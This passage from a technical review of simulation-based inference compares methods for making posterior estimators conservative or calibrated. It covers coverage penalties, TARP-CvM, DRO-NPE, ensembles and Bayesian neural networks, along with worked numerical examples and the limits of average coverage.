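The second stage is importance sampling, which weights the draws to correct for their coming from the prior rather than the posterior. For example, suppose the prior is uniform, four draws have densities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the true value has a density of 0.3. The estimate is the share of the total weight on draws with densities below 0.3, which is (0.1 + 0.2) / 1.6 = 0.19. Falkiewicz and colleagues draw from the prior because sampling from a ratio estimator's posterior requires another algorithm. A flow can supply posterior samples directly, but they used the same procedure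 for both.

The full loss is the estimator's usual loss plus λ times the penalty. The two-sided version of the penalty counts every gap and is meant to make the estimator calibrated. The one-sided version sets negative gaps to zero, so it counts only tail masses that are too small, and is meant to make the estimator conservative.

Two batches of four pairs show the difference:

| Rank i | Target i/4 | Overconfident batch: û | Gap | Cautious batch: û | Gap |
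|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.7 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two-sided penalty | | 0.141 | | 0.031 | |
| One-sided penalty | | 0.141 | | 0 | |

Four pairs are too few for a reliable penalty. Even the exact posterior rarely produces evenly spaced tail masses, so its two-sided penalty averages 0.052 in batches of four, which is higher than the cautious batch's penalty. For batches of N pairs, the exact posterior's average penalty is (N + 1)/(6N²), which falls to 0.0013 for the batches of 128 that Falkiewicz and colleagues used.

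This noise makes the one-sided penalty slightly favour wider posteriors, because their coverage falls short by chance less often. For an exact normal posterior with one parameter, batches of 128 and perfectly measured tail masses, this bias widens the posterior by about 2% at λ = 5 and roughly 10% at λ = 100.

### Gradients through a jump and a sort

The optimizer needs the gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's parameters, but the indicator provides no useful gradient because it is flat everywhere except at its jump. Falkiewicz and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which keeps the exact 0 or 1 when computing the penalty but replaces the jump with a ramp when computing gradients. The ramp slopes between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Training can then raise the network's density at θ* relative to the density at the draws.

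Sorting causes a milder problem because the values swap places abruptly, so the team used a differentiable sorting routine that smooths the swaps. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such a routine by exactly integrating the squared gap between the batch's cumulative distribution and the diagonal. The gradient then depends only on each value and its rank, and it pulls the value of rank i towards (i − ½)/N. In *Simulation-based stacking*, Yao, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and Domke (2023) had earlier trained on rank statistics of this kind to combine several approximate posteriors into one.

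### The 2023 experiments

Falkiewicz and colleagues used the same six tasks and eight budgets as the 2022 BNRE experiments. They set λ = 5 and L = 16 throughout and trained five networks for each combination of task and budget. They evaluated the networks by locating the credible regions directly on 10,000 test cases, so a network could not score well just by exploiting the shortcut in the penalty.

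With the one-sided penalty, CalNRE's average coverage curves were conservative everywhere except on SLCP at 1,024 simulations. Its expected log density was typically higher than BNRE's, close to that of the plain ratio estimator, and less variable from one network to the next.

CalNPE was conservative on five tasks but not on gravitational waves at any simulation budget. The team attributes both exceptions to too small a penalty weight. This is plausible, but they show no run with a larger weight on either task. On the queue task, extreme observations destabilized training at the four largest budgets, and the log density fell as simulations were added.

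On some tasks CalNPE had a higher log density than the plain flow, despite its penalty for poor coverage. Falkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the penalty reduces overfitting.

As with balancing, the penalty's weight matters. On Weinberg with 1,024 simulations, larger weights made CalNRE more conservative but less informative. The team recommends the smallest weight that gives a positive coverage AUC, which was 5 on this task. Because high coverage at some levels can offset low coverage at others in the AUC, a user who needs conservativeness at, say, 95% should check that level too.

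The two-sided penalty, which targets calibration, did worse than the one-sided penalty, which targets only conservativeness. Its coverage curves were S-shaped, with small credible regions containing the truth too rarely and large ones too often. Its coverage AUC was near zero, with its sign a matter of chance. Its log densities were also lower, so even by the measure of information it did worse.

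The penalty requires L extra density evaluations per pair. On a GPU, which runs them in parallel, training CalNRE on SLCP took about twice as long as training the plain estimator. On a CPU, training time grew roughly in proportion to L. Memory use grows with the batch size, the number of parameters and L. When simulations are slow, doubling the training time adds little to the total time.

### Sixteen draws from the prior

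The estimate of the tail mass gets worse as posteriors get narrower. Suppose the parameter values with a higher density than the truth make up 1% of the prior. The chance that all 16 draws miss them is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Every draw then has a lower density than the true value, so û is exactly 1, as if the truth were at the peak. Such a pair counts as safe under the one-sided penalty, even if the truth is far out in the tail of a narrow posterior.

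The problem gets worse quickly as the number of parameters grows. If the denser values span a tenth of the prior's range for each parameter, at least one of the 16 draws falls among them 81% of the time with one parameter, 15% with two and 1.6% with three. Falkiewicz and colleagues list high-dimensional problems as future work. A flow could avoid this difficulty by drawing from its own posterior instead of importance sampling from the prior.

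The same noise may explain two of the experimental results. It spreads the estimates out, leaving too many near 0 and 1. To make these noisy estimates look uniform, the two-sided penalty has to push the real tail masses towards the middle, which produces the S-shaped curve that the team observed. The surplus near 0 also causes the one-sided penalty to widen the posteriors more than necessary. That would fit the finding on Weinberg that more draws brought CalNRE's curve closer to the diagonal and raised its log density.

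### What a penalty of zero guarantees

Falkiewicz and colleagues state that driving the penalty to zero guarantees a calibrated or conservative estimator "under infinite sampling". Under that assumption, the claim is correct and close to true by definition, because with unlimited fresh pairs and exact tail masses, the one-sided penalty measures how far coverage falls below the stated level. A penalty of zero then means there is no shortfall. But training is not guaranteed to reach zero, because it trades off the penalty against the ordinary loss.

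A more serious problem is that training computes the penalty on the training pairs. A network that has memorized them can put a narrow spike of density on each true value. Every training value is then at a peak, so every tail mass is 1 and the one-sided penalty is zero, even though the network is wildly overconfident on new data. The two-sided penalty would reveal the problem, with a value of about 0.33 for a batch of 128.

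Both versions can miss milder overfitting. In the earlier example of a normal distribution fitted to five draws, the fitted variance matches the errors on those draws, so a coverage penalty would have nothing to correct. But squared errors on new draws average 1.5 times the average fitted variance, and at that ratio a 95% interval contains only 89% of new draws.

Computing the penalty on separate simulations would close this gap, but a scientist with a slow simulator has few to spare. Delaunoy lists the lack of theoretical guarantees as a limitation of training-based methods in general. Of the methods discussed in the thesis, only correcting the regions after training has a guarantee for a finite number of simulations, and that guarantee also holds only on average over observations.

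Even zero penalty on unlimited data would not show how much the estimator has learned. The prior and the exact posterior are both calibrated, and so is a family of estimators between them, which Remy and colleagues derive for normal distributions. In the earlier example with a prior standard deviation of 5 and a posterior standard deviation of 1, consider an estimator that moves its center only half as far from the prior mean as it should and reports a standard deviation of √7, or 2.65. Its coverage is perfect at every level, but it has lost 0.97 of the 1.61 nats of information in the data.

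### Two retests from 2026

Laplante and colleagues compared flows with the coverage penalty, balanced flows and plain flows on their four simulators. The coverage penalty produced conservative posteriors almost everywhere except on SLCP, which has five unknown parameters in this version instead of two. With few simulations, balanced flows were overconfident on Lotka–Volterra and on Inverse Kinematics, a task about the joint angles of a robot arm. Some runs with the coverage penalty failed for numerical reasons at larger simulation budgets, so the results for that method are incomplete.

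On the cosmology problem with 900 training simulations, the coverage penalty beat balancing on both coverage and log density, but its coverage curve was still below the diagonal at every level. People want conservative estimators for problems like this, and neither penalty made the posteriors wide enough.

Remy and colleagues retested CalNPE on versions of the SLCP, Weinberg, epidemic and Lotka–Volterra problems with one or two unknown parameters. They used λ = 100, the default in the released code, because the published value of 5 gave worse results. The table shows their averages over five networks and includes their own method, TARP-CvM, which the next part explains. Coverage error is the average distance between the coverage curve and the diagonal, whether the curve is above or below it.

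| Task | Simulations | Coverage error: plain flow | CalNPE | TARP-CvM | Log density: plain flow | CalNPE | TARP-CvM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCP | 1,024 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.101 | −2.34 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| SLCP | 8,192 | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0.038 | −1.41 | −1.38 | −1.35 |
| Weinberg | 1,024 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.031 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Weinberg | 8,192 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
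| Epidemic | 1,024 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Epidemic | 8,192 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 1,024 | 0.082 | 0.064 | 0.081 | −2.59 | −2.57 | −2.60 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 8,192 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.015 | −2.18 | −2.17 | −2.20 |

CalNPE had a lower coverage error than the plain flow in every row, with no visible loss of log density. Some of the gains are within the variation between networks, and the error on SLCP at 1,024 simulations hardly changed. On Mira, a calibration score that checks randomly chosen regions, CalNPE deviated most from the ideal in 10 of 12 settings. Remy and colleagues link this to the one-sided penalty, which does not penalize posteriors for being too wide.

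They conclude that plain flows are already nearly calibrated on these tasks. But they used 10,000 validation simulations to select each network, more than a scientist with a slow simulator would have.

### Training on samples alone

CalNPE and CalNRE have to evaluate a density many times per training step, which takes a lot of computation for diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models. These models also need better calibration. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software library for them, notes that neither the diffusion nor the flow-matching training objective alone guarantees calibrated credible intervals. In *OneFlowSBI* (2026), a flow-based estimator trained on 30,000 simulations was close to calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on a version of SLCP with added distractors.

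TARP-CvM requires only posterior samples. For each observation, it picks a reference point in parameter space and draws a ball around it that just reaches the true value. The fraction of posterior samples inside the ball is used in place of the tail mass. If the posterior is exact, these fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The loss measures their squared distance from uniformity, and a smooth approximation to the inside-or-outside test lets gradients pass back through the sampler.

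The choice of reference points determines which errors the test can detect. If the points don't depend on the observation, the prior passes the test. If they depend on it through a single fixed rule, errors on different observations can still cancel. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely observations. At the 50% level, one rule gives coverage of 0.7 on the first observation and 0.3 on the second, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, so both average to 0.5. Using the first rule on the first observation and the second rule on the second gives (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, which reveals the error.

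TARP-CvM therefore splits the observations with a random plane and uses different reference points on the two sides. It computes the loss separately for many such splits and averages the results. Remy and colleagues prove that, if the densities are continuous and positive everywhere, the exact version of this loss is zero only for the exact posterior, so neither the prior nor the half-informed estimator above can reach zero. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a trained estimator can still overfit to its training pairs. The loss also rewards accuracy and does not favor wider posteriors.

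The team tested TARP-CvM on diffusion models that reconstruct images in three problems: fluid flow, scattered waves and MRI scans. The images had between 16,384 and 204,800 unknown values, far more than in the earlier benchmarks. A calibrated model scores 2/3 on Mira, and lower scores mean overconfidence. The pretrained models scored 0.51 to 0.61, and further ordinary training did not fix this. TARP-CvM brought all three models into the range expected of a calibrated model. Two competing losses that also use only samples did so only for fluid flow.

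Posterior samples were 15% to 58% more spread out than the control's. The accuracy of the average reconstruction changed little on two problems and dropped by 0.8 decibels on MRI.

These results are promising but not conclusive. On scattered waves, the coverage error measured with balls was still 0.28 out of a maximum of 0.5, even though the Mira score looked right. On fluid flow, the rival losses improved the average reconstruction by about a decibel, so TARP-CvM may partly have compensated for a misplaced center by widening the posterior. On MRI, the calibration learned with a 20-step sampler disappeared at 100 or 500 steps. Fine-tuning also took 18 to 33 times as long as ordinary diffusion training.

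### Widening without measuring coverage

Laplante and colleagues deal differently with the problem of training data that look well covered. Their method, DRO-NPE, minimizes the worst average loss over all data distributions within a distance ε of the training set. In practice, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss equal to ε times the root-mean-square slope of −log q(θ | x) with respect to both the parameters and the data. Sharp peaks have steep slopes, so the penalty flattens them even where training coverage is perfect. For a normal posterior whose correct standard deviation is 1, setting ε = 0.14 raises the standard deviation that minimizes the loss to √1.28, or about 1.13, if only the slope in the parameter direction is counted.

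Unlike the coverage penalties, this method has a theoretical bound on miscoverage. If ε is large enough, the worst-case loss is, with high probability, an upper bound on the loss over unlimited data, which in turn limits miscoverage. But the values of ε for which this is proven are far too conservative to use. The team therefore chose ε on validation data, using a measure that penalizes both overconfidence and excess width, so the bound no longer guarantees the result.

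DRO-NPE was conservative on SLCP, and its coverage was close to the diagonal on two other simulators, though it was still slightly overconfident on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations. It had the best log densities overall, and its coverage on the cosmology problem was the closest to the diagonal. Training at a fixed ε took about 1.25 times as long as plain training on a GPU. Choosing ε added more time. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, one training run took 93 seconds and the full search took 1,521 seconds.

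## Averaging several networks: ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

An ensemble averages the posterior densities of several networks trained on the same simulations, which gives a wider result wherever the networks disagree. Unlike the methods described so far, it does not change the training loss, so there is no penalty weight to tune. It also needs no extra simulations, though five networks take five times as long to train as one. Bayesian neural networks extend the idea by averaging over a probability distribution of networks.

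### How averaging widens a posterior

An ensemble of M networks gives the posterior

q̄(θ | x) = [q₁(θ | x) + … + q_M(θ | x)] / M.

For ratio estimators, averaging the ratios and then multiplying by the prior gives the same q̄ as averaging the members' posteriors. The variance of q̄ is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

Suppose two networks return normal posteriors with a variance of 0.64 (a standard deviation of 0.8), one centered at −0.5 and the other at 0.5. Both means lie 0.5 from the midpoint, which adds 0.25, so the average has a variance of 0.89. If both posteriors were centered at 0.5, the average would be the same as either of them, with a variance of 0.64, so averaging does nothing about an error that all the networks share.

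The table shows how this affects coverage and accuracy when the exact posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Estimator | Variance | Coverage of its 95% region | Loss in expected log density (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 95% | 0 |
| Either network alone | 0.64 | 84% | 0.253 |
| Average of the two densities | 0.89 | 93% | 0.005 |
| Average of two networks that share the same error | 0.64 | 84% | 0.253 |
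| Average of the two networks' quantiles | 0.64 | 88% | 0.058 |

This example favors averaging because the two errors cancel exactly, yet the averaged density is still slightly overconfident. The last row instead averages the quantiles of the two distributions (their 5% points, their 10% points, and so on), which moves the center to the right place but adds no width. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives conditions under which averaging quantiles produces a sharper forecast without making it overconfident. Averaging densities is safer when the networks' posteriors are already too narrow.

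Averaging densities also never lowers the expected log posterior density below that of the average member. The logarithm is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log q̄(θ | x) ≥ [log q₁(θ | x) + … + log q_M(θ | x)] / M.

This holds for every pair of a parameter value and an observation, so it also holds on average over simulated pairs. The two sides are equal only where all the networks give the same density. Unlike balancing or a coverage penalty, averaging can therefore widen a posterior without losing information.

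This compares the ensemble with its average member, which is the relevant comparison for someone who would otherwise train and use a single network. The best member may score higher than the ensemble, but by at most ln M (1.6 nats for five networks), because the ensemble's density q̄ is at least 1/M of any member's density.

### When the extra width is enough

Averaging removes more overconfidence when the networks disagree more. Let D be the variance of the networks' means around the ensemble's mean. For any true value, the squared error of the ensemble's mean equals the average squared error of the networks' means minus D. The ensemble's reported variance equals the networks' average variance plus D. Averaging therefore raises the reported variance by 2D relative to the squared error.

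In the example, each network has an average squared error of 1.25 and a predicted variance of 0.64, a gap of 0.61. Since D is 0.25, averaging lowers the squared error to 1 and raises the variance to 0.89. This closes 0.5 of the gap and leaves 0.11.

By this measure, an ensemble stays overconfident if its members' gap is larger than 2D, and is too wide by 2D if its members have no gap. Forecasters have averaged experts' probability distributions since at least 1961 and know both cases well. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that averaging distinct forecasts with the right spread gives a forecast with too much spread. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* derives the same excess, twice the expected disagreement, for a family of scoring rules. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), reports that averaging overconfident experts can improve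 calibration, but that the average may remain overconfident if the experts differ little.

Statisticians usually treat the extra width of an averaged forecast as a defect. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) removes it by passing the forecast through an increasing function fitted to past outcomes. Someone who wants a conservative posterior may prefer to keep the extra width.

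### Ensembles in practice

Hermans and colleagues tested two kinds of ensemble in their 2021 survey, each with five networks. In a deep ensemble, all the networks train on the same simulations and differ only because of random factors in training, such as their starting weights. In bagging, each network trains on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the simulations.

Deep ensembles consistently raised coverage, but not always enough to prevent overconfidence. Bagging did not always raise it, which surprised the team because resampling should make the networks disagree more. They suggest that each network does worse because it has less data to learn from, since a resample of a large training set leaves out about 37% of the simulations.

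An ensemble can be no wider than a single fit, as the earlier example of a normal distribution fitted to five draws shows. The variance of a single fit averages 0.8 times the true variance. In bagging, the means fitted to different resamples vary, which adds 0.16 times the true variance if there are many resamples. But the resamples contain repeated draws, so the average variance fitted to them falls to 0.64 times the true variance, and the total is again 0.8. A deep ensemble does no better here, because every member that fits the five draws by maximum likelihood finds the same mean and variance. Deep ensembles help with neural networks because many different settings of the weights fit the same simulations about equally well.

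Using ratio estimators on SLCP, Hermans and colleagues found that larger ensembles covered the truth more often, for both deep ensembles and bagging. If the networks' means scatter independently, an ensemble of M networks captures on average 1 − 1/M of the variance of that scatter. That is half with two networks, 80% with five and 99% with 100, so most of the gain comes from the first few networks. The main comparison used only one ensemble per setting, so it does not show how much the result varies from one ensemble to the next.

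Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) recommend ensembling balanced estimators as a safe practice because they consider balancing and ensembling complementary. They did not test the combination in their main experiments. The arithmetic above supports their advice for overconfidence, since balancing shrinks the members' gap and averaging then subtracts 2D. If balancing has already made the members conservative, the ensemble will be even wider relative to its error, but it will still score at least as well as its members do on average.

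Disagreement between networks can also serve as a warning. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of networks in an ensemble. On a problem with two parameters, the average divergence fell in inverse proportion to the number of training simulations and then leveled off. They attribute this leveling off to randomness in training, which more simulations do not remove. An ensemble's extra width therefore shrinks with more simulations, as it should, but does not disappear.

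For two normal posteriors of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. In a second test with five networks, one parameter and 10,000 simulations, the largest divergence was 0.07, which corresponds to a shift of 0.37 standard deviations. The networks disagreed much more when Alvey and colleagues gave them data with a bump that the simulator could not produce. Two very different posteriors cannot both be close to the exact one, so a large divergence proves that at least one network is wrong. The networks may still be wrong when the divergence is small, because they may all have converged on the same wrong answer.

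### A probability distribution over networks

A Bayesian neural network treats the weights w, the numbers that define a network, as unknown quantities and applies Bayes' rule to them. It starts from a prior p(w) and multiplies it by the density that the network with those weights gives to each of the N training pairs:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) × p(θ₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(θ_N | x_N, w),

where D now stands for the training data. The posterior for a new observation is the average of p(θ | x, w) over this distribution. With few simulations, many different networks remain plausible, and their disagreement widens the average.

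With few simulations, the result depends heavily on the prior over weights, which is usually an independent, zero-centered normal distribution for each weight. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such priors give a poor starting point. On SLCP, they averaged the posteriors of untrained networks drawn from normal priors of various widths. None of the averages was calibrated, and training on a few simulations cannot be expected to correct that.

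They therefore looked for a prior over networks whose average output is the parameter prior p(θ), which is always calibrated. Putting all the probability on a single network that returns p(θ) would achieve this but prevent any learning, so they used a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Each function f(θ, x) takes a parameter value and an observation and returns a density. A mean function sets the average of these functions at each point, and a kernel sets how far and how smoothly they vary around it.

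Setting the mean function to p(θ) makes the averaged posterior calibrated for any kernel. The average of f(θ, x) is then p(θ) at every pair (θ, x) by definition, so the averaged posterior equals the parameter prior, which is calibrated. In the experiments, the parameter priors were uniform, and the standard deviation of the functions around them was half the prior density.

A Gaussian process is not a neural network, and some functions drawn from it are not valid densities because they go below zero or do not integrate to one. The team therefore adjusted the mean and standard deviation of every weight until randomly drawn networks matched the Gaussian process as closely as possible at randomly chosen pairs of parameters and data. This takes no simulations if the ranges of the parameters and the data are known. On SLCP, the average of the untrained networks was then almost perfectly calibrated.

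The proof covers the estimator only before training, and no similar guarantee holds afterward. The hope is that training on a few simulations will leave the estimator close to its conservative starting point.

Computing p(w | D) exactly is not feasible for a network with many thousands of weights. The team approximated it with an independent normal distribution for each weight, called q(w), and trained the means and standard deviations to maximize

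E_q[log p(θ₁ | x₁, w) + … + log p(θ_N | x_N, w)] − T × KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)).

The first term rewards networks that fit the simulations, and the second penalizes departures from the prior. The temperature T is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference, and lower values weaken the prior. Setting T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every simulation 100 times. After training, the program draws 100 networks from q(w) and averages their posteriors.

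### Results with ten simulations and with 1,800

Delaunoy and colleagues tested these networks on SLCP, Two Moons, Lotka–Volterra and the epidemic on a grid, with budgets starting at around ten simulations. They compared the networks with ordinary and balanced estimators and with ensembles of five. They trained each method three times and reported medians.

At T = 1, the 2024 study reports a positive coverage AUC even with about ten simulations. In the thesis completed four months later, Delaunoy more cautiously describes the coverage AUC as "positive, or only slightly negative", which is still a clear improvement on the other methods, including ensembles.

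The drawback is a large loss of information. The Bayesian networks' posteriors narrow slowly as simulations are added, and according to Delaunoy the networks may need a few orders of magnitude more simulations to match the expected log density of ordinary estimators. In theory, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and the two converge, but someone with a slow simulator will not be able to run enough simulations to reach that point. At T = 1, that person has to choose between a vague posterior that is usually safe and a sharper one that may be wrong.

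Lowering the temperature T gives intermediate results. At T = 0.01, the networks reached high log densities with fewer simulations but were sometimes overconfident. In one SLCP example with a small budget, the 95% region excluded values that the posteriors trained on large budgets included, though it was less overconfident than the ordinary flow's region. The team recommends raising T if the estimator is overconfident and lowering it if it predicts poorly. Tuning T takes trial and error, as does tuning the penalty weights.

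The same study includes a test on a real cosmology problem, using the Quijote simulations of how matter clumps together. Running 44,100 of these simulations took more than 35 million hours of processor time, or about 800 each. The task was to infer the density of matter and the strength of its clumping from 24 numbers that describe how galaxies cluster at different distances. The team used 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing.

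A single ordinary network was overconfident when it trained on few of these simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and also had a higher expected log density than the ordinary network. It was already calibrated and informative with a few hundred simulations.

This is encouraging, but the Bayesian network predicted poorly at T = 1, so the team used T = 0.01, which was sometimes overconfident on the benchmarks. With only 200 test cases, the coverage estimates are rough. The team also compared the Bayesian network with a single network. Since averaging alone raises both coverage and log density, an ensemble of five might have achieved some of the same gain without a specially designed prior.

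Training a Bayesian network takes about as much computation as training an ordinary one, apart from the initial fitting of the prior. Each prediction takes 100 network evaluations instead of one, but this is negligible compared with an 800-hour simulation. Delaunoy also notes that independent normal distributions over weights are a simple approximation, and that better approximations might recover some of the lost information.

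### Doubt about the network and spread within its answer

A wide posterior can arise in two ways. Each network may give a wide answer, or the networks may give narrow answers that differ. The first kind of width is called aleatoric uncertainty and ideally reflects what the data leave open. The second is called epistemic uncertainty and reflects doubt about which network is right. Delaunoy and colleagues separate the two with an identity for the entropy H, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

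H[q̄] = average of H[q_w] over networks + I(θ; w).

The last term, the mutual information between the parameter and the weights, measures how much one would learn about θ by finding out which network to trust. It is zero if all the networks agree. For the two normal posteriors centered at −0.5 and 0.5, the total entropy is 1.36 nats, of which 1.20 comes from the spread within each posterior and 0.16 from uncertainty about which network to trust. A single network that returned the averaged density would have the same total entropy, but all of it would be in the first term.

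On SLCP, the second term, which measures doubt about the network, was substantial for ensembles and Bayesian networks. Balanced flows had no such term because they use a single network, and they reached better coverage by widening that network's posterior. Separating the two sources of width helps a scientist decide what to do next, because more simulations reduce doubt about the network, whereas only better measurements reduce the spread that the data leave open. It does not affect coverage, which depends only on the final posterior. With a balanced flow, a scientist cannot tell how much of the width comes from the data and how much from the penalty.

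The second term can mislead when simulations are very scarce. For the Bayesian networks at T = 1, it was low at the smallest simulation budgets, rose as the budget grew and then fell again. With almost no data, all the networks return something close to the parameter prior, so they agree. A low value can therefore mean that the networks have learned the posterior, that they have learned nothing, or that they share an error. Only the total width distinguishes the first two cases.

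If a scientist corrects the credible regions after training, having few simulations adds another source of uncertainty. The correction uses separate simulations to choose a cutoff, and the region keeps every parameter value whose estimated density is above it. Cabezas, Rodrigues and Izbicki (2026), in *A Three-Way Testing Framework for Quantifying Epistemic Calibration Uncertainty in SBI*, compute a range for this cutoff and sort parameter values into inside the region, outside it or undetermined. For example, with 100 simulations ranked from highest to lowest by the estimated density of their true parameter value, the cutoff for a 95% region could lie anywhere from the 90th to the 100th.

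The undetermined zone shrank as the team raised the number of calibration simulations from 1,000 to 4,000. In a three-parameter model of brain activity, the zone was still large for one pair of parameters with 8,000 simulations. The method treats the trained network as fixed, so the zone does not reflect uncertainty about the network itself.

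## What good average coverage leaves unprotected

Expected coverage is an average over simulated cases, so an estimator can do well on it and still be overconfident about the one observation a scientist has. Its coverage can also change with the units of the parameter and may not carry over to real data. Correcting the regions after training can guarantee average coverage, which none of the training methods can do, but guaranteeing coverage for each observation requires further assumptions.

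### Averages over easy and hard cases

Suppose an estimator's 95% regions contain the true value 98% of the time for nine-tenths of observations and only 68% of the time for the remaining tenth. The expected coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, so the estimator passes a test of expected coverage. But a scientist whose observation belongs to that tenth has an almost one in three chance of getting a region that misses the true value.

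This can happen when a network ignores part of the data. Suppose half of all measurements come from a precise instrument with a standard error of 0.5 and half from a crude one with a standard error of 2. If the network never learns to use the label that identifies the instrument, the best 95% interval it can report under a flat prior is the measurement ±3.29 for both instruments. That interval contains the truth for practically all the precise measurements but only 90% of the crude ones.

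Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this for a single parameter in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*. An estimator that returns the exact posterior given only some feature of the data passes the usual rank test, no matter how many test cases there are. In the extreme case, the estimator ignores the data entirely and returns the prior.

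Average coverage can be enough for astronomers who combine posteriors from 10,000 observations, as Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*. It is less reassuring when each case matters by itself. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) imagines a method that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups could object to calling its error rate 5%.

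### Testing for local failures

Zhao and colleagues developed the local coverage test to find such groups. For a single parameter, it works as follows:

1. Simulate new pairs and, for each one, compute the share of the estimated posterior that lies below the true value.
2. Choose a level, such as 5%, and mark each pair with 1 if its share is below that level and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark from the observation. Where the posterior is exact, the prediction should be 0.05.
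4. Repeat this for other levels and average the squared differences between prediction and level.
5. Replace the shares with random numbers between 0 and 1 and retrain the second model, many times over, to see how large that average gets by chance.

With a perfect second model, the test would detect any error in the posterior at any observation. A real model can miss a badly covered group because it has to find the group by itself. Among 1,000 test simulations, 100 come from the tenth of observations with 68% coverage, and about 32 of those fall outside their 95% regions instead of the expected 5. The excess is easy to see for anyone who knows which 100 to look at, but a model that smooths over the group will predict close to 95% coverage there, and the test will pass. A group that makes up one observation in a thousand would be even harder to find, because it would supply only one test case.

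*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) trains a classifier to distinguish simulated pairs from pairs in which a draw from the estimated posterior replaces the true parameter value. If the classifier's output at some observation differs from 0.5, the estimated posterior there is probably wrong. On standard benchmarks, this method outperformed local tests based on credible regions. Deistler and colleagues recommend both kinds of test in their 2025 guide.

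Both tests depend on a second model, a weakness that Delaunoy describes as another layer of approximation. A classifier that has learned nothing also outputs 0.5 everywhere, so a test can pass because the posterior is good or because the second model is poor. Zhao and colleagues found that their test's power depends on the second model's prediction error. They recommend choosing the model with the lowest error on validation data, which requires still more simulations.

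### Regions that change with the units

Coverage tests use the smallest credible regions, and which region is smallest depends on how one expresses the parameter. In Delaunoy's example, a parameter θ has a standard normal posterior. If θ is the logarithm of a mass, exp(θ) is the mass.

| | 95% region for θ | The same region in terms of exp(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest region for θ | −1.96 to 1.96 | 0.14 to 7.10 |
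| Smallest region for exp(θ) | −3.65 to 1.65 | 0.026 to 5.19 |

Only the first region contains a mass of 6, and only the second contains a mass of 0.1. Taking the exponential squeezes low values together and spreads high values out, which raises the density at the low end, so the smallest region moves there.

An estimator can be conservative for θ and overconfident for exp(θ). Suppose the exact posterior is a standard normal, and an estimator returns a normal distribution centered 0.5 too low with a standard deviation of 1.2, making the same error for every observation. This estimator is conservative for θ at every level, and its 95% region contains the true value 96.6% of the time, but its 95% region for exp(θ) contains the true value 93.0% of the time.

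For most estimators, whether they are conservative depends on the choice of parameter. Delaunoy writes that a change of parameters can make any conservative approximation overconfident, but the exact posterior and the prior are exceptions because they keep perfect coverage in any units. Delaunoy suggests choosing a parameter for which experts would regard a flat distribution as uncertain, or replacing the smallest regions with regions based on a loss function that does not depend on the units.

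Changing the parameter's units affects the coverage penalty but not balancing. The coverage penalty compares densities at different parameter values, so it encourages caution only in the units used for training. Balancing compares the posterior with the prior at the same parameter value, and a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the balance sum does not change.

### Data the simulator cannot produce

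Coverage tests use simulated data, so they don't measure coverage on real data that the simulator could not have produced. Statisticians call a simulator misspecified if no parameter value makes it reproduce the real process.

*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) starts with a simple case. A simulator draws 100 values from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and reports their average and standard deviation. The real data contain extra noise, which raises their standard deviation to about 2.24. In simulations the reported standard deviation is almost always between 0.8 and 1.2, so the networks were never trained on a value like that. The exact posterior does not depend on the reported standard deviation, because under the simulator's assumptions it contains no information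 about the mean. All the networks were accurate without the extra noise, but with it, a posterior estimator and a network that learns the likelihood gave posteriors that did not overlap.

The team then tested posterior, likelihood and ratio estimators on this problem, on SLCP and on a model of market volatility, at four levels of misspecification. In the volatility model, for example, they imitated a market shock by multiplying the values at 16 of the 100 time steps by 5 to 20. They measured coverage against the exact posterior for the altered data, so the results reflect the networks' errors rather than the simulator's. As misspecification increased, coverage generally fell and varied more between networks. The networks had trained on 10,000 or 100,000 simulations, so a lack of training simulations was not the main cause.

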